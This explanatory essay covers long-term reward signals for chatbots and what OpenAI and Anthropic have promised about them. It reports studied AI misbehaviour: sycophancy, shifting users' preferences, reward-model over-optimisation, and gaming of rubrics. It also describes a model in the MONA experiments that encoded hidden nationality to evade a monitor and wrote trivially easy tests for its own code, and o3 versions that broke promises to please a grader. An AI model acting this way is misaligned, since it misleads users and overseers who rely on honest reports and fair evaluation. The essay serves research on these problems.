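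Suppose one of these participants had a real dispute, did not apologise and lost a friend. If she still believes a month later that she was right, she may well say in a survey that the chatbot gave her good advice and that she is better off without the friend. Cheng and colleagues measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so it is unclear how long the change in beliefs lasts. If it fades within weeks, a delayed survey would largely avoid the problem. A developer could also ask whether she and the friend are still in touch, because her answer to that is harder to distort than her opinion of the advice.

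A chatbot that keeps talking to someone between the advice and the survey can also affect what that person remembers. If it often reminds the seller how miserable he was in his old job, he may come to believe that resigning saved him from that misery.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse what happens when an AI system can change the preferences by which people judge it. In their model, θ represents a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ is the reward that a person in that state would assign to an event. The system's actions can change θ, so the designer has to choose which version of the person does the scoring. Each choice roughly corresponds to a signal that a chatbot developer could use:

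| Who scores each step | Total reward over H steps | Closest signal |
|---|---|---|
| The person at that moment | Σ R_θt | Repeated wellbeing questionnaires |
| The person at the end | Σ R_θH | Hindsight rating |
| The person at the start | Σ R_θ0 | Progress towards a goal recorded in advance |
| A standard chosen for them | Σ R_θ* | Expert judgment |

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not want to see. He scores the first one at −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If Bob scores each step at the time, the system breaks even after two steps and benefits from having converted him from the third step onwards. If he scores every step at the end, the system benefits from the first step, because the converted Bob approves of that step too. They therefore describe scoring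 at the end as "carte blanche" for influence.

A chatbot may be unable to raise hindsight ratings by misinforming people about external facts, but it can still raise them by changing what people want, which is a serious problem for these ratings. For example, instead of helping the seller pay his rent, it could convince him that only timid people worry about rent.

Scoring by a person's initial preferences has a different flaw. In another example, Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that serves his initial preferences will keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them himself. Similarly, a developer could record in April that the seller wants to run his own business and judge the chatbot by that goal in August, but the seller might have changed his mind for good reasons by then.

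Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either can reward harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. One accepts only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. A developer also cannot simply forbid influence, because some people use a chatbot to change, for example to learn a subject or stop smoking.

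### Losing unhappy users before the survey

A chatbot can also raise its average rating by driving away people who would have rated it badly. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two conversational styles, and the developer later asks all of them to rate the style they used from 1 to 5. The response rate is 30%, except among the 150 people who strongly dislike style B, where it is only 5%.

| Style | What all users think | True average | Expected answers | Average of the answers |
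|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 would give a 4, 300 a 3 | 3.70 | 210 fours, 90 threes | 3.70 |
| B | 850 would give a 4, 150 a 1 | 3.55 | 255 fours, 7.5 ones | 3.91 |

Style B is 0.15 points worse but appears 0.21 points better in the survey. With these numbers, the survey ranks the styles wrongly if fewer than about 19% of the unhappy users answer.

Video platforms weight responses to correct for nonresponse, but this weighting would not let a developer record unhappiness that people never report.

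A better remedy is to follow up with a random sample of the people who did not answer, perhaps paying them to respond. Out of 100 nonrespondents who used style B, about 19 would rate it 1. The developer should also compare response rates (30% for style A and 26% for style B). If an update raises the average rating but reduces the number of answers, the developer has reason to be suspicious.

Training on later ratings can make the problem of missing responses worse. If a certain kind of curt reply makes some people leave for good, few of their conversations will be rated, so training will rarely penalise those replies. Immediate ratings have a similar gap, since someone who closes the app in anger may not click thumbs-down. Expert judges avoid most of this problem because they can read the conversations of people who left, although they can't see what happened to those people afterwards.

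### Exploiting errors in a survey predictor

Few users answer late surveys, so training has to rely mostly on a predictor's estimates of how users would answer. Every predictor makes mistakes, and training tends to push a chatbot towards the kinds of reply that the predictor overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model to score well on a smaller reward model and tracked how it scored on the large one. Its score on the large model rose at first and then fell, while its score on the smaller model kept rising.

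The researchers found a simple formula for the case in which a language model writes n replies and the predictor picks the best:

True gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selection moves the output from what the model would normally write. α determines how quickly the true score rises at first, and β determines how soon the predictor's errors outweigh the benefit. The gain is highest when d = α / 2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, values chosen for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the predictor picks the best of about 1,400 replies and falls to 1.16 when it picks the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

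More training data led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the predictors were hardly better than chance, which is discouraging for a developer with few survey answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, are more encouraging. They show that, leaving out constants, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to:

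√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, which corresponds to d² in the earlier formula. The predicted effect of M closely matched their tests, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and again had a large model in place of people. Under the formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 41%, so a small set of survey answers could be quite useful.

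The natural log of the number of comparisons, log M, also limits how far training can usefully move a chatbot from its starting point. It is 6.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 13.8 for a million, so a developer with 1,000 survey answers should let the chatbot drift only about half as far as one with a million clicks. Training as hard on the survey answers as on the clicks risks passing the point after which more training makes the chatbot worse.

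Both sets of experiments probably understate the problem with surveys. Their predictors learned from the same judge that later measured success, so the errors came from limited data, random noise and the predictors' limitations. A survey predictor also learns from people already influenced by flattery, and collecting more answers will not remove that bias.

An imperfect predictor does not always make a chatbot worse. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, one that overrates every reply by the same amount does no harm. Errors are dangerous when they favour replies a chatbot can easily produce, such as flattering ones.

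Developers can slow over-optimisation by collecting new judgments on the chatbot's latest replies and retraining the predictor, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of the research, reports that the gains shrink with each round. This remedy is also much slower for late signals, because a developer can collect clicks on new replies the same day but must wait eight weeks to measure regret at eight weeks. Meanwhile, it must pause training or use a predictor that has not been trained on the new replies. In this respect, late signals are easier to game than immediate ratings.

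A developer that uses late answers only to compare finished versions of a chatbot can avoid this problem by surveying enough users of each version, because it then doesn't need a predictor to fill in the missing answers.

### Pleasing the expert judge

When a model grades answers against criteria that experts wrote, a chatbot can learn to satisfy the model without satisfying the experts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on medical criteria, using a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the chatbot's answers to 1,000 difficult health questions against criteria written by physicians.

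The two judges' scores rose together at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. Excess generosity would have raised the weaker judge's scores throughout, but it would not have made the stronger judge's scores fall. The chatbot's answers also became more uniform and formulaic late in training.

To keep the chatbot from relying on any one criterion, the researchers left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. This helped but did not stop the decline. Leaving out half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. In a similar experiment with science questions, it reduced the drop from the peak to 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 without it.

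Training can also make answers look more expert but less accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose answers gained citations, legal jargon and length during training, while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. A chatbot trained on wellbeing criteria might similarly learn to name the user's feelings and suggest another perspective in every reply, without engaging with the user's problem.

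Regular checks by a stronger judge or human experts would help a developer notice such a decline and stop training earlier. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much, but those checks were enough to find the peak.

### Rewarding outcomes or forecasts

If a developer trains a chatbot on outcomes measured weeks later, the chatbot can get credit for everything it did in the meantime, including changing the user. Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of counting rewards over a longer period. The chatbot can learn kinds of influence that take many conversations. It also has more time to make up for any reward it loses at first by influencing someone, as in Bob's case. But delayed harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes, begin to count against it.

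Carroll and colleagues also consider a simplified setting in which a person's preferences can change permanently from one set to another, and the person scores each step as it happens. They prove that if the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run, then over a long enough period the best strategy is always to change them.

There is still little evidence from chatbots. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. But the training was unstable, and they suspect their method was too weak to find longer strategies.

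Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose leaving long-term planning to an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning values a step by its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects to follow. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, instead uses:

Value of a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

Under MONA, the reward for each remark depends only on the overseer's judgment at the time, not on later results. Suppose a chatbot gradually convinces a lonely woman that her sister doesn't understand her, and months later she calls it the best adviser she has ever had. Ordinary training on her praise could reinforce the early remarks about her sister. Under MONA, that praise wouldn't affect their reward, and a sensible overseer would give them low scores.

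Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks where a model could cheat over several steps. In one, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor did not catch it. In one pair of examples, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.

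In another task, a model wrote software tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

In the loan task, the researchers also tried replacing the overseer's forecast with an actual result. They let a fixed version of the model complete the second step and used its decision to score the first. The model again learned to cheat by hinting at nationality. MONA therefore requires an overseer to judge whether a step seems wise without seeing how it turned out. A value model trained on users' later outcomes, which is one way to score individual replies, would not meet this requirement.

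MONA is almost the opposite of a hindsight rating. It is meant to prevent harmful plans spread over several steps, which Farquhar and colleagues argue hindsight feedback can reward. They acknowledge that it can't prevent sycophancy in a single reply, the problem Liang and colleagues used hindsight to address. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. Sycophancy in single replies is the better-documented problem in chatbots, which favours hindsight ratings for now, but that could change as chatbots advise the same people over months or years.

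MONA also depends on the overseer's approval, and a model may learn to seek approval for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this tendency can grow during training. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which a grader rewarded completing tasks while company leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave the models a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise.

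| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side with the grader more on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

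These results come from coding tasks and unfinished versions of one model, so they may not apply to ordinary conversations with a finished chatbot. If they do, a high score from an expert judge may show only that a model has learned what the judge rewards. The model might then behave differently when it detects no judge or is wrong about what the judge rewards. Developers would need to test for this separately, because a model that follows the judge behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions whenever the judge rewards what the developer intended.

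The table lists the ways a chatbot could still game each signal, but not how often it would learn to do so. Because every signal can be gamed in at least one way, a developer could train on one signal and check the result with another that has different weaknesses and wasn't used in training.

| Signal | Inflating expectations | Changing values or memory | Losing unhappy users | Exploiting predictor errors | Pleasing an expert judge |
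|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Open | Partly open, with little time to act | Open | Open, but new ratings arrive quickly | Does not apply |
| Delayed survey before the outcome | Open | Open | Open | Open, and new answers arrive slowly | Does not apply |
| Hindsight rating | Closed for external facts, otherwise open | Open | Open | Open, and new answers arrive slowly | Does not apply |
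| Reported wellbeing | Open, but broad scores barely move | Open, but broad scores barely move | Open | Open if the developer trains on predicted answers | Does not apply |
| Expert judgment | Closed where the judge can check the facts | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Does not apply | Open |

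## What developers have promised and what they have disclosed

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer trains its chatbot on long-term signals, because companies seldom publish their reward signals. OpenAI made several public commitments after it withdrew the April 2025 update. For each commitment, it matters whether the company only stated an aim, also described how it would measure progress, or also published evidence that the measurement changed training.

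| OpenAI's commitment | Stated aim | Measurement described | Published evidence of a change in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | None | None |
| August 2025 | Measure usefulness over the long term | Daily, weekly and monthly return | Only a statement that the use of feedback had changed |
| October 2025, expert council | Define and measure wellbeing | None | None |
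| October 2025, clinicians | Better replies in mental health crises | Clinicians' grades and automated tests | Fewer undesired replies after training |
| October 2026, Model Spec | Look beyond immediate approval | Tests of whether replies follow the Spec | None specific to this aim |

### From satisfaction to usefulness

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It didn't specify a survey question, waiting period or weight, so the phrase could mean anything from a survey after three months to a renewed subscription. The company also promised to let users choose among several personalities, which outsiders could at least check. By late 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, customers could pick styles such as "candid" or "friendly". But letting people choose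 a style doesn't measure how they fare with it. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three styles, more than half chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

OpenAI's fuller account, published on 2 May, was mostly about how it releases models. The company said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Under these rules, the testers' unease about HH might have stopped its launch. OpenAI did not include long-term satisfaction in its planned changes, and the new checks take place before launch, when hardly anyone has followed the model's advice for as long as a month.

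In August, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term". Usefulness is arguably a better target than satisfaction, since people can be satisfied with advice that did them no good. The company did not describe the improved measurement, but said it already tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It also said that it cared less about clicks and time spent, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked.

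OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The pop-up had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so users who wanted to stop might click the second even if the chat hadn't helped them. A count of those clicks would therefore be poor evidence of usefulness. The company said it holds itself to one test: whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. The question is sensible, but two employees could answer it differently about the same model without using any data.

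### The expert council

OpenAI then recruited outside specialists to advise it on wellbeing. The company wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that their input would help it "define and measure well-being". It named the members that October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Most were researchers in psychology, child development and digital mental health. Some had already advised on which parental controls to build first and how to word the message telling parents that their teenager may be in distress.

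The council's early discussions were partly about what wellbeing is, which suggests that OpenAI had not yet settled on a measure of it that it could use in training. The question is a reasonable place to start, because a chatbot can improve someone's mood without making them less lonely. The members advise OpenAI, which remains responsible for the decisions. In its announcement, OpenAI gave them no power to block a release or publish their own findings. As of December 2026, the company appears not to have published a wellbeing measure based on their work.

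OpenAI's work with clinicians went much further, because the company trained on their criteria and published results. But the criteria mostly cover emergencies, so they leave out questions like whether the hot-sauce seller should resign. The results describe ChatGPT's replies but not how the people who received them fared.

### What the Model Spec covers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) bars the chatbot from pursuing goals of its own, including revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a free-plan user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved reply is that the free plan may still serve them well. The chatbot may also politely push back when a request is against the user's best interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision.

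That edition's section on forbidden goals did not mention time spent with the chatbot. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described the section as a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is closer to a promise about training. How much it restricts OpenAI depends on the word "non-beneficial", because a company can't identify non-beneficial time unless it can measure benefit.

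A rule about what a chatbot may aim for doesn't limit what its developer rewards in training. If OpenAI rewarded replies that brought people back, training would make such replies more likely even if the model had no goal of earning money. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out details such as the training recipe. Users can cite the Spec to show that a flattering reply is a fault, but they can't use it to find out which training signal produced the flattery.

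OpenAI released a set of tests along with the March post. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and marking notes, that at least one researcher reviewed each prompt, and that another model grades the replies. Later models followed the Spec more closely, although a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by newer rules. The tests provide useful evidence about behaviour, but they compare replies with OpenAI's own rules, so a chatbot could pass all of them and still leave regular users lonelier.

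OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases where people most need its abilities. The chatbot should consider how a user might respond to missing information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, it can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already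 made.

For the hot-sauce seller, this would mean that the chatbot mentions the rent and then writes his resignation letter if he still wants it. The passage partly answers the worry about paternalism, but it also complicates training on later satisfaction. If a value model predicts that he will regret resigning, a chatbot trained on that prediction might learn to stall over the letter or write a weak one, which is the kind of substitution OpenAI rules out. A developer would have to reward the later outcome and separately penalise replies that take over the decision.

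Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the chatbot should do in difficult cases. This is a serious gap for training on long-term wellbeing, where the difficult case is a user who still wants encouragement after a warning and will probably regret it.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI also acknowledges that its models in everyday use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The German article adds that OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules on style, which should now follow users' preferences more closely. This could give users' immediate approval some influence again, because warmth and praise are partly matters of style.

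### Code Orange

OpenAI was measuring whether users came back to ChatGPT long before it began discussing wellbeing with its council. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about whether a demonstration impressed people. The company now describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

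In October 2025, the month OpenAI introduced its wellbeing council, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

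The technology newsletter Platformer reported, around the launch of GPT-5.2, that OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement. If so, the company had already lost engagement by reducing flattery when it set a target for growth. It could still have met the target without more flattery, through faster answers or new features. The reports contain no evidence that the target changed any reward signal, and there is equally little evidence that the promise of long-term satisfaction did. But the growth goal had a number and a deadline, which makes it easier for a team to work towards and harder to postpone.

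OpenAI said that in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). This feedback concerned how pleasant the chatbot was to talk to, and the company did not say whether it used it in the reward or only in designing the settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

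### Return visits as evidence of value

OpenAI argues that when people return to ChatGPT, it shows they find it useful. In its view, if the chatbot helps people, they will want it to do more and will subscribe long term, so the company's goals match theirs. Helpful products do tend to keep their users. But for return to be a valid measure, people who come back must also have been helped, and a version that brings back more people must have helped them more.

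There is a good case for using return rates. Most people drop a tool that wastes their time, rival chatbots are easy to try, and subscribers have to find the service worth the money. Return rates also cover every user, including the unhappy ones who leave, whereas few people answer surveys. If a curt chatbot drove away its critics, its survey average could rise, but its return rate would fall.

People also return to chatbots out of habit or dependence. Suppose 6,000 people use a chatbot every day, 5,700 because it helps them and 300 out of habit. A more flattering version attracts another 300 who come only out of habit. Daily use has risen by 5%, the size of the Code Orange goal, and about 90% of daily users still come for help, but none of the growth comes from people the chatbot helps. Return rates can therefore be a fair sign that a product is useful but a bad way to choose between two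 versions of it.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want a relationship-seeking chatbot more while liking it less, which suggests that this worry is realistic. Companion apps are a cruder example. When Replika, an app for creating AI friends, began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI when Replika was using its technology, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the risks of training chatbots to keep people coming back were "not only foreseeable" but foreseen.

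Payment is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people keep paying for things they barely use. A 2006 study of American health clubs by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that members on monthly contracts paid about $17 a visit when they could have paid $10 a visit with a ten-visit pass. People also pay for flattery. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and within days OpenAI agreed to keep the old model for paying customers. It said it would consider how many people used GPT-4o in deciding when to retire it.

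By early 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, or roughly 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate. Some begged Altman to keep it, and others tried to rebuild it on their own computers. One wrote that other models say "I love you", while GPT-4o had made them feel it. A clinical psychologist told the reporter that socially isolated people might benefit from practising on a friendly chatbot, but that some users could grieve for it as they would for a lost friend. A developer that measured satisfaction by return rate would count all these people as satisfied customers. They are a small group that doesn't represent ChatGPT's users, and their attachment doesn't prove that the model harmed anyone.

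People can also return less often because a chatbot has helped them. If the hot-sauce seller gets his accounts in order and finds a bookkeeper, he may not need the chatbot for months. OpenAI regards a shorter visit as a possible success, and the same reasoning applies to fewer visits, at least for people who come with a problem rather than a daily task.

A developer could treat a drop in users' return rate as a reason to look for a fault. Before treating a rise as a good sign, the developer would need other evidence, such as returning users' answers when asked whether they use the chatbot more than they want to.

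### What other developers have said

Anthropic has published a general standard for what its chatbot, Claude, should do for people. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the document, a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and believes it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but concedes that Claude's replies may fall short.

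In the constitution, Anthropic writes that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, whom we return to for the value they add and not out of compulsion. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but it should also show that it cares about the person having other support.

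Unlike OpenAI's argument about return, Anthropic's distinguishes good reasons for coming back from bad ones. Neither a return rate nor a statement of values shows which reasons people have. A developer could ask users in a delayed survey whether, on reflection, they endorse their reliance on the chatbot. Anthropic's constitution doesn't specify such a survey or how its results would affect training.

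Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations. The passage Willison quotes describes a classifier that checks whether Claude pushes back, holds its position when challenged, gives praise in proportion to merit and speaks frankly. Anthropic published the rates even though they were not favorable to the company. Like OpenAI's tests, the figures cover the chatbot's replies and don't measure how those replies affected the people who read them.

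Some of the most specific disclosures concern short-term signals. Meta's researchers published the weights they gave to users' heart reactions, and Slingshot AI described the predictions of user behaviour it used to build its mental health chatbot, both in enough detail for outsiders to criticise. OpenAI has not published comparable detail about how it uses long-term satisfaction, so outsiders cannot judge whether its approach is better or worse.

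### What an outside check would require

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, addressing a similar problem in recommendation systems, defines long-term value by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. It regards the settings people choose for themselves as the most reliable evidence of those preferences. This approach is doubtful for chatbots, because GPT-4o's defenders explicitly said they preferred the model, and it is still unclear whether it was good for them.

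The outside surveys about regret that the institute suggests would transfer more easily. They could also ask about loss of self-control, which the institute treats as another sign that a product is failing its users. Researchers could run the surveys without a company's help and might learn that many regular users wish they used ChatGPT less. But they could not trace the regret to a particular change in training, because only the company knows which version each person used.

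A developer would have to provide the rest. *Better Feeds*, the institute's wider 2025 report on recommendation systems, proposed that platforms disclose the metrics they use, keep long-running comparison groups and publish the results.

To disclose a metric, a chatbot company would have to publish the exact survey question, how long after a conversation it asks the question, and what share of people answer. It would also have to explain where it uses the answers, because a survey that managers look at before a launch has much less influence than one used in the training reward. If the company published the survey's weight in training, it should also publish the accuracy of the model that predicts survey answers, since the weight means little without it.

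Comparison groups are harder to arrange for a chatbot than for a video platform, which can leave some randomly chosen users on an old ranking for a year. People left on an old chatbot would miss improvements in mathematics or crisis support, and that might explain any difference in their wellbeing. A better test would compare two versions with the same abilities and safety training that differed only in how much weight later signals had in training. The developer would need thousands of answers per group, including some from people who had stopped using the chatbot.

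Such a test would be too expensive for a small developer, since it would mean training and running two models for months. OpenAI has run live comparisons of candidate models and took part in the month-long trial with MIT, so the main obstacle for the largest companies is probably unwillingness.

The company should also commit to publishing the results before it sees them, and should report how many users come back alongside measures of their wellbeing. That would directly test OpenAI's argument that people returning is a sign of usefulness. The argument would gain support if a change brought more people back and also left them less lonely or with fewer regrets. If more people came back but their wellbeing fell, OpenAI would have to stop treating return as a sign of usefulness, at least for that kind of change.

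Regulators can demand some of this information. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm. The seven included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, which makes a companion app. The commission can use such orders to obtain metrics that companies don't publish, but the public sees only what the commission decides to release.
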